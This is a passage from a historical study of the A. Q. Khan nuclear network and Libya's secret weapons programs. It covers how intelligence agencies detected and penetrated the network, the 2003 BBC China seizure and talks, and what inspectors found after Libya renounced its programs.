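Much of the network's trade passed through Dubai, where a Sri Lankan businessman, B. S. A. Tahir, ran a family computer company. He had met Khan in the 1980s while selling air conditioning to the Pakistani laboratory. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) said that Tahir used the company as cover for shipping centrifuge parts and laundering the payments, and called Khan the network's director and Tahir his deputy. Tahir told police that the network was a loose group with no head or deputy head, an account that would have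 made his own role look smaller.

In 2001 Tahir offered a Malaysian engineering firm, SCOPE, what looked like an order for oil and gas equipment. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes a factory with about 30 permanent staff. The factory machined 14 types of part from 300 tonnes of aluminium that no export control covered, and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, supervised the work and took back each drawing when a part was finished. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this explanation.

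The police concluded that the company had known nothing. As Dawn noted, they had a reason to be lenient, since the company belonged to the prime minister's son. But the finding is plausible, because even Malaysia's own nuclear specialists could not say for certain, when the police showed them photographs, that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

The South African suppliers had far more reason to be suspicious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, Tahir asked an engineer named Gerhard Wisser at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999 to find a maker for "certain pipe work systems", which he said were for a refinery. Wisser didn't quite believe him but accepted a $1 million commission and brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's old enrichment program. Over three years, Meyer's factory built a two-storey steel system to feed uranium gas through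 1,000 centrifuges.

Meyer admitted that he knew he was building part of an enrichment plant. He said he did not know for whom, and Tahir had refused to meet him. He built the system in an open part of his factory where any visitor could see it. Wisser said he had thought the system was for purifying water, an explanation that a magistrate said lacked "the ring of truth".

This arrangement worked much like compartmentation in a government program, but it relied mostly on ordinary business habits. Suppliers are used to customers who keep their plans confidential, and few companies will turn down a large order because the buyer is vague about the end use. The weakness was that every supplier kept invoices and shipping papers. Investigators reached Meyer through the records of a single lathe, which had gone from Dubai to his factory and back and then turned up in Libya. When police raided the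 factory in September 2004, they found the whole system packed in 11 containers, because Meyer had ignored Wisser's advice to melt it down. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) reproduces one of the text messages between the two men: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all."

### The offer in the Iraqi files

Governments could have learned of this business much earlier from documents in Baghdad. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a middleman told Iraqi intelligence officers that he spoke for Khan. According to their memo, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group* (1990), Khan would provide designs for a bomb and obtain equipment from Western Europe "through a company he owns in Dubai". The officers noted that Khan and the middleman wanted money.

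*Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) reports that the price was $5 million up front and a 10 per cent commission on materials. According to a sales pitch that came with the offer, quoted in Rediff (2010), Pakistan had spent ten years and $300 million on its bomb, but Iraq could have one in about three years for $150 million.

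Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of Iraq's nuclear program, suspected the offer was a trap. His staff suggested asking for a sample of the drawings. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that they never received one. The Gulf War began three months after the offer.

UN inspectors found the correspondence in 1995 among the papers at Hussein Kamel's farm. The IAEA questioned both Iraq and Pakistan. Khan and the Pakistani government angrily denied making any offer, and the agency still hadn't established whether the offer was genuine when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Scott Ritter, a former UN inspector, wrote in OpEdNews that Israeli military intelligence also studied the file and noted that the Iraqis themselves had feared deception.

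Caution was reasonable, since a swindler could have used Khan's name. But the memo described a seller in Pakistan with European suppliers and a company in Dubai, which closely matched how the network turned out to work. The CIA already had reports that Khan was supplying Iran. No public account shows that anyone connected the memo with those reports in the 1990s.

### When agencies knew, and when they acted

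Western agencies knew who Khan was by 1979 at the latest, but they learned much more gradually that he was exporting. Two former American officials who read the CIA's 1989 reports told the Los Angeles Times that the reports described Khan giving Iran centrifuge designs and parts. Robert Einhorn, who saw the Iranian material when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991, said officials knew that Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was buying. They also thought Iran had turned to Russia instead.

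James Lawler, who led the CIA team that worked against Khan, gives a similar explanation. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network* summarises a recent interview in which he said, "We were very slow." The agency took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but never imagined he would start supplying other countries.

In late 1998 American intelligence picked up signs of the trade with North Korea. By April 2000 British and American agencies had evidence that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. They also realised the scattered reports of the 1990s were about a single international business. By March 2002 they knew the business had moved its base to Dubai and was making parts in Malaysia.

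Governments took even longer to act. In January 1999 Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to stop the nuclear dealings with North Korea. Sharif denied there were any. His successor, General Pervez Musharraf, later removed Khan from his laboratory, but Khan continued to run the network. Nobody acted against the network as a whole until the second half of 2003, about 14 years after the first reports of exports and more than three years after the agencies understood what the network was.

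### Decoy companies and the Tinner family

Pakistan was very hard to spy on, and its security services protected Khan's laboratory. Khan became easier to watch when the Libyan order forced him to use factories and offices abroad, because his associates had to telephone and email each other across several countries. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later said of Khan, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

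Lawler dates the start of the operation to late 1997 or early 1998. In Spyscape's *Special Relationships, Part 3*, he says he decided that he would "have to become a proliferator" to defeat proliferators. His team set up companies abroad that appeared to sell equipment for weapons programs, and within months people from Khan's network were approaching them. The companies also supplied sabotaged goods. No more than ten people at headquarters worked only on the operation.

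Lawler has a stake in the story, and his memory for dates is poor. He puts India's first nuclear test in 1970 or 1971, though it took place in 1974. But his account of the decoy companies has some support. The New York Times reported, in a passage that OpEdNews reprints, that a CIA front company had signed a contract to pay members of the network $1 million for its secrets.

Those members were the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich Tinner had worked with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco joined the business. All three eventually worked for the CIA, but accounts of when they started differ. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies says NYT* reports that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later brought in his father and brother. Albright and Rietz write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the family turned on the network in 2003. According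 to a Swiss parliamentary report described by Swissinfo, six CIA agents came to Marco on 21 June 2003 with what they said was a search warrant and got him to cooperate.

Both dates could be right if Urs started first. The difference matters because Urs began working at the Malaysian factory in April 2002. If he was already working for the CIA, he was its agent while he supervised the production of thousands of parts for Libya's centrifuges. If he wasn't, the agency recruited its best insider only a few months before the last shipment left.

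When Urs stopped working at the factory in October 2003, he took his personnel file and the hard disk from his office computer. Malaysian police thought he was covering his tracks. The journalist Ron Suskind later wrote that the CIA had coordinated Urs's departure from Malaysia with the seizure of the parts on their way to Libya.

The Tinners apparently did not tell the CIA about nuclear weapon designs in their possession, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008). In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything police had seized from the family, including these designs, to keep the designs out of the wrong hands (*Fall Tinner*, a 2009 report by a parliamentary oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte). The family pleaded guilty in 2012 under a plea bargain that spared them from having their CIA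 work exposed in court (DW, *Swiss court ends nuclear puzzle*, 2012). Much of the evidence that could settle when they changed sides is therefore gone.

### Was it right to wait?

Einhorn said the United States could have stopped the network "as we knew it" at any time. Officials debated whether to do so at once or to keep watching until they could dismantle all of it, and those who wanted to wait won.

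The agencies had good reasons to wait. An early raid would have caught a few middlemen and warned the rest, who could have started again with other companies. It might also have revealed how the agencies were listening. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, whose help Washington badly needed after the September 2001 attacks, so any case against him had to be overwhelming. Defenders of the policy point out that it ended with Libya giving up its program and handing over evidence that shut the network down. John Wolf, a senior State Department official, called it "a textbook case of government doing things right".

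But Khan was still selling. Libya received weapon designs in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had identified it as a likely customer. George Perkovich, a nonproliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said he couldn't see what anyone had gained by waiting, given that Iran had obtained centrifuges and possibly a weapon design.

The network also found out that it was under surveillance, and in the summer of 2002 its members started shredding papers and deleting emails. They had more than a year to do this before the arrests, and investigators have had great difficulty determining whether the network had other customers.

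Iran is a weaker argument against waiting to act against Khan than Perkovich suggests. Most of the known sales to Iran took place between 1987 and the mid-1990s, before the CIA had any operation inside the network. The failure in Iran's case was neglecting the 1989 reports, and the officials who chose to watch Khan from 2000 can't fairly take all the blame for it.

Whether waiting was justified is a closer question for 2000 to 2003. The hardware that reached Libya in those years did little harm, because Libya never got a plant running and later surrendered the equipment. The designs were harder to recover. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form, and governments can't know that they have found every copy of a file. Waiting until the summer of 2002 is easier to defend than waiting longer, because by then the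 network was already destroying its records.

### How much did Pakistan's government know?

Pakistan's official position is that Khan acted without authority. Lawler largely agrees. He says that some generals were on Khan's payroll but that this did not make his sales state policy.

A good deal of evidence indicates that at least some Pakistani officials knew about the network. Government cargo planes sometimes carried the shipments. Tahir told police that uranium and centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. In 1999 the government published an advertisement for nuclear exports that listed gas centrifuges. The missiles from North Korea went to the state, and it is hard to see how the army could have accepted them without asking how Pakistan was paying.

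According to journalists who attended an official briefing, Khan said in his confession to investigators that a former army chief, Aslam Beg, had approved the help to Iran and that two other army chiefs had supported the North Korean deal. Khan had a strong motive to spread the blame, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

Yourish and D'Souza report in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* that Musharraf said he first heard suspicions about Khan in February 2000 but that Washington gave him no evidence until October 2003. The State Department replied that it had been sharing information for years.

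Musharraf and Tenet held the decisive meeting in New York. According to Lawler, Tenet laid out what the CIA had collected, and Musharraf responded with the threat quoted in the headline of Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). Spyscape dates the meeting to late December 2003, during the UN General Assembly. Heads of government normally attend the assembly in September, so early autumn is more likely, and it would also fit Musharraf's account better. Musharraf may have been genuinely angry, but he must have heard the accusation before.

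On this evidence, senior Pakistani officers probably knew about Khan's dealings with North Korea and may well have approved the early sales to Iran. The evidence that the state approved the Libyan deal is much weaker, since Khan ran most of it from outside Pakistan.

### The three dates

On 4 February 2004 Khan apologised to the nation on Pakistani television and accepted responsibility for the sales. Musharraf pardoned him almost immediately. Khan spent years under house arrest and received a state funeral when he died in 2021.

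The time Khan's exports stayed hidden can be measured from the offer to Libya in January 1984 or from the first known sale, to Iran in 1987. Suspicions of Khan in the 1970s don't count as detection of the exports, because they concerned Pakistan's own program. The best date for confirmation is early 2000, when British and American intelligence concluded that he was running an international network.

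| | Date | Years after the 1984 offer | Years after the 1987 sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion of exports | 1989 | about 5 | about 2 |
| Confirmation | early 2000 | about 16 | about 13 |
| Public exposure | 4 February 2004 | about 20 | about 17 |

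## Libya's secret programs and the road to December 2003

Libya, the Khan network's biggest customer, tried for more than thirty years to get a nuclear bomb. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. During those talks, the two governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Scholars and officials still disagree about whether the seizure, the invasion of Iraq or years of sanctions and diplomacy did most to persuade Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

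### Buying what Libya could not make

Qaddafi took power in a coup in 1969. The next year his representatives asked China to sell Libya a nuclear bomb, and they later tried Pakistan and India. All three refused. Qaddafi said in 2004 that in those early years nobody had considered where or against whom Libya might use a bomb. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter that relies on Libyan accounts where possible, reports that Libya also gave Pakistan's nuclear program $100–500 million in the 1970s in exchange for "full access". Libya seems to have received only some scientific training.

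Libya ratified the non-proliferation treaty in 1975 because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying a research reactor. Between 1978 and 1981, Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger but declared only 1,000 tonnes to the IAEA.

Libya had plenty of oil money but very few scientists. IAEA experts who came to help with peaceful research found equipment idle because Libya had nobody to run it. In 1986 Libya received a Japanese-made plant for processing uranium, in pieces and without assembly instructions, and took until 1998 to put it together. According to the IAEA, a foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that ran.

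In 1995 Libya went back to Khan, whose network could supply complete machines. Libya successfully tested a single centrifuge by October 2000 and began assembling three cascades, the largest with 64 machines. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type.

Khan could not supply everything a nuclear weapons program needs. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that dictators in weak states lack the institutions to manage such a program, however much foreign help they get.

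Libya had more success with simpler weapons. It made mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and had a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Libya reportedly dropped mustard gas on Chadian troops in 1987, according to Salama in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* Most of its missiles were ageing Soviet models. UN sanctions restricted its missile purchases from 1992 to 1999, but it reportedly got parts and technology from companies in China, India and the former Yugoslavia, according to Hart and Kile in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*. North Korea helped it build a longer-range version of the Scud.

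### What outsiders knew by 2002

Libya hid its centrifuge program much better than its ambition to acquire nuclear weapons. It had asked three governments for a bomb, and in the late 1970s it also asked Moscow for a heavy-water reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. A senior Soviet official later said that both sides obviously understood the purpose was military.

The presidential commission that called American intelligence agencies "dead wrong" about Iraq judged their work on Libya much more favorably. Its *Case Study* (2005) reports that analysts correctly believed Libya had mustard gas and bombs to carry it, though they overestimated the amount of gas. Until 1999, they considered Libya "an inept bungler, the court jester" among countries seeking nuclear weapons.

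In 1999 the agencies estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later, after learning of Khan's sales to Libya, they moved the date to 2007. The commission criticised the second estimate because analysts, after first taking Libya too lightly, now gave too much weight to its purchases. They had again treated buying parts as if it were the same as being able to use them.

The public heard almost nothing about this. A Pentagon report in 2001 said Libya had made little progress, and the CIA's public reports did not mention enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program* contrasts these reports with a senior intelligence official's later statement that there had been signs of an enrichment program since the late 1990s. Neither the IAEA, which inspected Libya's declared sites, nor Israel knew about the program. An Israeli parliamentary committee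 later complained that Washington and London had kept the information from their ally.

### Six months of talks without an agreement

In October 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Qaddafi proposing talks about Libya's weapons. Libya answered in March 2003, when the invasion of Iraq was imminent. Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, told the British intelligence service MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air".

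*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), a study for the CIA's journal by a former member of President Bush's national security staff, describes what followed. A British intelligence officer flew to Washington on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began. Within a week, Bush and Blair agreed to test the offer through their intelligence services. George Tenet, the CIA director, gave the job to Stephen Kappes, a senior clandestine officer. Even Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did not learn of it until September.

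Kappes and a British colleague first met Kusa in Geneva in mid-April. While they waited for him in a hotel breakfast room, former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked in, and the British officer ran to intercept the Libyans and take them to another floor. Kusa eventually admitted that Libya had broken nearly every arms control treaty it had signed, but he wanted a "sign of good faith" before Libya gave anything up. Kappes refused to offer anything until Libya had verifiably disarmed. Meetings in late May and August brought no further progress.

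In early September Qaddafi received the two men in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He ranted at them for about fifteen minutes, then calmly said he wanted to "clean the file". He angrily denied having banned weapons. He also objected to inspections but said that "visits" by experts might be acceptable, though nobody set a date for one.

### The seizure at Taranto

Libya kept buying centrifuges throughout these talks, and the parts for its large order had begun arriving in December 2002. *They Will Laugh at Us* describes a two-track policy dating from the 1990s, in which Qaddafi sought a deal with the West while building a bomb in case he didn't get one. Bush administration officials had raised Libya's weapons with Kusa in 2001, at about the time Libya was paying Khan for a complete enrichment plant.

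American and British agencies could follow the deliveries because they had agents inside Khan's network. In late September 2003 they learned that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). The commission credits "innovative collection efforts" with detecting the cargo, but the details are still classified.

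The CIA told Urs Tinner and its other sources in the network that seizing the ship would probably make Khan suspect a mole. Bush and Tenet also moved against Khan in Pakistan before the seizure. Tobey dates Tenet's confrontation with President Musharraf to 25 September, eight days before the ship was seized, which settles the uncertainty in other accounts.

The ship's owners agreed to divert it after it passed through the Suez Canal, when it was less than two days from Libya. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) adds that an American warship escorted it. On 3 October, officials in the Italian port of Taranto removed five 40-foot containers of centrifuge parts labelled "used machine parts".

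The Bush administration presented the seizure as a success for its Proliferation Security Initiative, an agreement among governments to stop such shipments, but officials later disagreed about how much credit the initiative deserved. Tenet wrote that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with that program", while Kappes said the initiative was why they could bring the ship into port. Tobey sensibly thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened without the initiative, but that it was easier because Germany and Italy had already committed to help.

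### From the ship to the announcement

John Bolton, a senior State Department official who did not know about the talks, planned a press conference about the ship. Tenet stopped him because the White House wanted to confront Libya privately. On 7 October a British officer presented the evidence in Tripoli. The Libyans replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks started. The order was older than the talks, but Libya had had six months to cancel it.

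Libya now agreed to let American and British experts in, and their first visit ran from 19 to 29 October. The Libyan staff who met them did not know who the visitors were, and some seemed to suspect that Qaddafi was testing their loyalty. To get small concessions, the visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave. They learned more about Libya's missiles and chemical weapons, but the Libyans still insisted that their nuclear work was for electricity.

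On 20 November, at a hotel in the English countryside, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of a bugged conversation from February 2002 in which Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear program discussed centrifuges. According to a Libyan record that British journalists found after Qaddafi's fall, Kappes said that in other circumstances Powell might have talked about it at the UN. He also brought a friendly message from Bush. During the experts' second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons program and showed them the weapon designs they had bought from Khan.

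The talks then turned to what Libya would say in public. The first draft it brought to a meeting in London on 16 December did not mention having any banned weapons or programs. After six hours its negotiators agreed to more specific wording. Qaddafi still hesitated, so Blair telephoned him on 18 December and promised a positive response to a clear statement. The next day Libya's foreign minister announced the decision, and Qaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

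### Did the invasion of Iraq frighten Qaddafi?

Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement only five days after American troops "dug Saddam out of his hole". Spencer Abraham, the energy secretary, and Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, also credited the war. Salama cites a report that Qaddafi told the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, "I saw what happened in Iraq, and I was afraid."

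Saddam's capture is the weakest part of this case. American troops found him on 13 December, the day after the experts finished the visit during which Libya revealed its nuclear program. *They Will Laugh at Us* reports that the capture made Qaddafi hesitate, because he feared he would be next even if he disarmed. The invasion had a similar effect earlier in the year. He warned his foreign minister that the Americans would "laugh at us and document that we have WMD".

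Libya approached Britain before the invasion of Iraq began, so the fall of Baghdad can't have been its original reason, though fear of a war that was plainly coming could have been. Qaddafi was certainly afraid of the United States, but that fear was a reason to keep seeking a bomb as well as to make a deal.

### Did the seizure force his hand?

*Case Study* calls the seizure "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programs. An American official told the press that afterwards the Libyans "saw how much we knew about what they were doing". The timing supports this view, since six months of meetings had produced no date for a visit, but the experts arrived 16 days after the ship docked at Taranto.

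Libya had started talking in March, before the seizure, and a senior intelligence official denied at the time that the seizure was the trigger. It probably mainly affected how much Libya gave up. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that the Libyans repeatedly admitted only what the Americans and British already knew. Without the ship and the recording, Qaddafi might well have surrendered his chemical weapons and secretly kept his centrifuges.

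Seif al-Islam said the discreet handling of the seizure had reassured his father, because governments looking for an excuse to attack would have publicised it. He had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to saying that Libya had been caught. But Qaddafi's repeated questions about whether he could trust Bush suggest that reassurance did matter.

### Was it sanctions and diplomacy?

Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, called Libya's announcement the result of "painstaking diplomacy" going back six or seven years. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, credited containment, sanctions and diplomacy. Martin Indyk, who negotiated with Libya for the Clinton administration, said Libya had offered to give up its weapons as early as May 1999. The administration was more interested in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people.

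Sanctions had hurt Libya badly. In 2003 it produced half as much oil as it had at its 1970s peak, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, but the United States would not lift its own until Libya addressed its weapons programs.

Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes Libya's decision to give up the program as "long in the making". She writes that one faction hoped to end the country's isolation, while another had a stake in the program, allegedly including personal profits from the black market. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) records her view that the invasion of Iraq may have affected the timing of the decision but not the decision itself.

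Her interviews are the best evidence of what Libyans thought, but officials who felt humiliated by talk that the invasion of Iraq had scared them were unlikely to admit it if it had. American officials had the opposite bias, because Bush was running for re-election and needed a success to offset the failure to find weapons in Iraq.

Diplomacy alone is hard to credit for Libya's decision to disarm, because Libya's nuclear purchases grew as its relations with the West improved. Sanctions best explain why Qaddafi wanted a deal, but until October 2003 he seems to have hoped to get one without giving up his nuclear weapons program.

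The program's poor progress may also have made it easier to give up, as the commission suggests. But Seif al-Islam and the program's head both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from a bomb. She considers that unrealistic, but if Libya's leaders believed it, they thought they were giving up something valuable.

### The three dates

The period of concealment can be counted from 1970, when Libya first tried to buy a bomb, or from 1995, when it returned to Khan. The later date is more useful for judging how well Libya hid its enrichment program, because Libya had no working centrifuge to find before then. The best date to use for confirmation is that of the seizure at Taranto. The commission called the cargo "definitive proof" of secret enrichment, although the agencies had been fairly sure for some time.

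| | Date | Years after 1970 | Years after 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion of enrichment | late 1990s | nearly 30 | less than 5 |
| Confirmation | 3 October 2003 | about 33 | about 8 |
| Public exposure | 19 December 2003 | about 33 | about 8 |

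## What Libya's renunciation revealed and what it left hidden

In January 2004, within weeks of Libya's announcement, American, British and IAEA experts were cataloguing its weapons programs and shipping the most dangerous equipment out of the country. They found parts for thousands of centrifuges but no finished cascades. Libya disclosed far more than Iraq had in 1991, but it omitted several nuclear deals and kept hundreds of mustard-filled munitions that became known only after Qaddafi's fall in 2011.

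### Centrifuge parts in unopened boxes

Khan's network sold Libya two kinds of centrifuge, which inspectors called the L-1 and the more advanced L-2. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libya received 20 complete L-1s and most of the parts for 200 more. In April 2002, before finishing any of its three cascades, Libya moved the equipment to another site for security reasons. Libya said it had never put uranium into a centrifuge.

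Libya had made less progress with the L-2s. It received two complete machines in September 2000 and then placed a large order for more. In January 2004, inspectors found parts from that order still in unopened boxes, but no rotors, the cylinders that spin. A rotor is very hard to make because it has to be strong, light and almost perfectly balanced.

Libya may have planned to make the rotors itself. It had a machine shop for the centrifuge program, and Tobey reports that the Americans removed 38 tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. They also took flow-forming machines, which can shape metal into thin tubes.

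The seizure of the BBC China missed one container of L-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the renunciation. Libya reported it to the IAEA.

### Plenty of uranium in the wrong form

Libya's uranium concentrate contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium. Libya left 587 tonnes of this undeclared, but it had no duty to report that portion because it arrived before Libya's inspection agreement took effect in July 1980.

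But centrifuges run on uranium hexafluoride, and Libya had no way to make any. The Japanese-made plant could produce several other uranium compounds, but the equipment for the final step never arrived. Libya therefore ordered 20 tonnes of hexafluoride from Khan's network and received about 2. Uranium makes up 67.6 per cent of the compound's weight, so even if all of it was natural uranium, the delivery contained only

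*2,000 kg × 0.676 × 0.0071 ≈ 9.6 kg of uranium-235*

That amount is well under half of the 25 kg the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb, and no real plant recovers all of it.

It is still unclear who made the hexafluoride. American and British intelligence officials told Malaysian police that "enriched" hexafluoride had gone from Pakistan to Libya in 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. Some American officials later suspected North Korea. The intelligence officials were wrong about the enrichment, since laboratory tests found only natural and depleted uranium. IAEA analysts compared impurities in the material with historical databases and found no match, according to the agency's 2008 report on Libya's program. They did work out the cylinders' route.

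### The bomb documents

Libya handed over the weapon documents it had bought from Khan's network, and American officials took them away under IAEA seal in January 2004. Press reports soon traced the design in the documents to a Chinese weapon of the 1960s, whose plans China had shared with Pakistan. By 2008 the IAEA had established the likely origin of most of the sensitive information, but it did not publicly name the country.

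Libyan officials said they had done nothing with the bomb documents and had not even checked whether they were credible. The IAEA inspectors found this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. They visited universities, factories and missile workshops but found no site dedicated to making weapon components. Libya said it had never had any other bomb documents, a claim the inspectors considered "practically impossible" to prove or disprove.

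### How far had Libya got?

Observers disagreed about Libya's progress partly because some counted what it had bought and others what it could operate.

| Step towards a bomb | What Libya had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium concentrate | 2,263 tonnes | Nothing |
| Turning it into hexafluoride | A plant it had never run with uranium | Equipment for the final step |
| Hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | The other 18 tonnes it had ordered |
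| Small cascades | L-1s that had run singly | A finished cascade |
| A full enrichment plant | Parts for thousands of L-2s | Rotors, and supporting equipment still abroad |
| A weapon | Design documents | The ability to make the components |

In February 2004 an expert told Reuters it was "a disturbing sign" that Libya had accumulated so much through its purchases without the IAEA noticing, according to Business Recorder's *Libya secretly made bomb grade plutonium* (2004). The headline refers to a separate discovery that in the 1980s Libyan scientists had irradiated small uranium samples in the research reactor the IAEA was inspecting and had separated a tiny amount of plutonium from two of them.

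Hart and Kile, however, concluded that Khan's shortcuts had not brought Libya appreciably closer to a nuclear weapon, because the country's scientists and industry could absorb so little of the technology. Tobey thinks the American assessment of the nuclear program was "likely spot on", but the presidential commission had criticised the estimate that Libya could have a bomb by 2007.

The commission's argument about timing is stronger. Libya took about three years after the first L-1s arrived to run one successfully, and it never finished a cascade of 64. To have a bomb by 2007, it would have had to master thousands of more difficult machines in about four years and obtain much more hexafluoride. Khan's network might have sped this up by sending finished rotors and specialists, so Libya's own record is not a reliable guide to how long a bomb would have taken with continued help.

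### Chemical weapons, missiles and a biological program nobody found

Libya joined the treaty banning chemical weapons early in 2004 and declared its stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague. The declaration covered nearly 25 tonnes of bulk mustard agent, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014). American intelligence had expected about 100 tonnes. Libya also declared 3,563 empty bombs designed to carry chemical agents, which workers crushed with bulldozers.

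American agencies had been right that the factory at Rabta made chemical weapons. In 1990, after the United States threatened to bomb it, Libyan workers burned piles of tyres and painted scorch marks on the buildings to fake a fire. Libya stopped making mustard gas there later that year.

Libyan officials did not disclose the full number of bombs at first. They admitted to only 1,500 when the first American and British team visited in October 2003, and later explained that they had not yet believed Qaddafi would go through with disarmament.

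Western agencies knew more about Libya's missiles than about its other weapons programs. When the Libyans showed the visiting team one version of the Scud, the team asked where the longer-range Scud-Cs were. In March 2004 a ship carried the Scud-Cs and their launchers away. Hart and Kile saw no sign that Libya was developing a missile to carry a nuclear warhead.

In 2003 John Bolton told Congress that the United States had long been concerned about Libya's pursuit of biological weapons, but the experts uncovered no program. The American and British governments reportedly still believed that Libya had built some agricultural and pharmaceutical plants partly with germ weapons in mind. Visiting an ordinary factory can't establish whether its builders had that intention.

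IAEA inspectors also investigated persistent rumours about the Great Man-Made River, a huge scheme that pipes water across the desert. They visited a reservoir and a pumping station and found no sign that either was used for anything other than supplying water.

Hart and Kile judge that public information before 2003 was fairly accurate on missiles and chemical weapons but poor on the nuclear and biological programs. This is roughly what one would expect, since a chemical factory is a large building that foreign companies help to construct, whereas boxes of centrifuge parts can sit in any warehouse. Secret intelligence on the nuclear program was much better because the CIA had agents in Khan's network.

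### What Libya revealed about Khan's other customers

Libya gave the IAEA a computer hard drive and two compact discs. One disc contained a full set of L-1 drawings with instructions for assembly and testing, and the other had similar material on the L-2. The hard drive held a promotional film about a nuclear laboratory in the country that had supplied the L-1s.

IAEA experts compared the drawings with what inspectors had seen in Iran. They concluded in a second IAEA report, from August 2004, that both Libyan designs resembled early European ones and shared features with Iran's centrifuges. This was strong evidence that the two countries had used the same source.

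Inspectors found specks of enriched uranium on some of Libya's centrifuge parts, which could have meant that Libya was secretly enriching uranium. Libya said the specks had come with the foreign equipment. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge components to test, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

Libya also provided details of its payments to the network, which helped the IAEA trace the network's manufacturers and suppliers, along with shipping papers and interviews. Investigators learned that much of the equipment Libya ordered under its 1991 deal with Khan never reached it and stayed in storage in Dubai after UN sanctions interrupted the deal. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it.

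American and British intelligence had known the outline of the network since 2000. Libya's disclosures added equipment and records that the IAEA could examine itself and present to other governments without anyone having to reveal an agent.

Some of the most worrying material was outside Libya. Members of the network had documents on casting and machining highly enriched uranium that were more up to date than a related document in Iran. Libya said it had received its own bomb documents only on paper.

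### What Libya left out of its nuclear history

On 29 December 2003 Libya gave the IAEA a four-page summary of more than 20 years of secret work. It omitted the early meetings with Khan, as well as Libya's search for information on a heavy-water plant and detailed designs for four other nuclear facilities.

The IAEA did not see the designs, which were on microfiche, until December 2006. They included one for a plant to extract about 10 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, enough for a bomb. Inspectors tracked down some of the engineers who had worked on the drawings in 1986. The engineers had known the work was secret and the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the customer was. The most sensitive parts of the designs were missing, and the numbers on the two storage boxes suggested that there had once been more.

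Libya blamed repeated reorganisations for the loss of its records. This is partly believable, because the same official had run the program since 1995 and the main omissions concerned earlier years. But a government is unlikely to forget a meeting at which Khan offered to sell it centrifuges.

The IAEA called a statement "consistent" with its findings when the evidence supported it, and "not inconsistent" when there was too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. In 2008 it judged Libya's account of its large L-2 order "consistent", but its overall verdict on Libya's nuclear history was only "not inconsistent".

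### The mustard shells found after Qaddafi's fall

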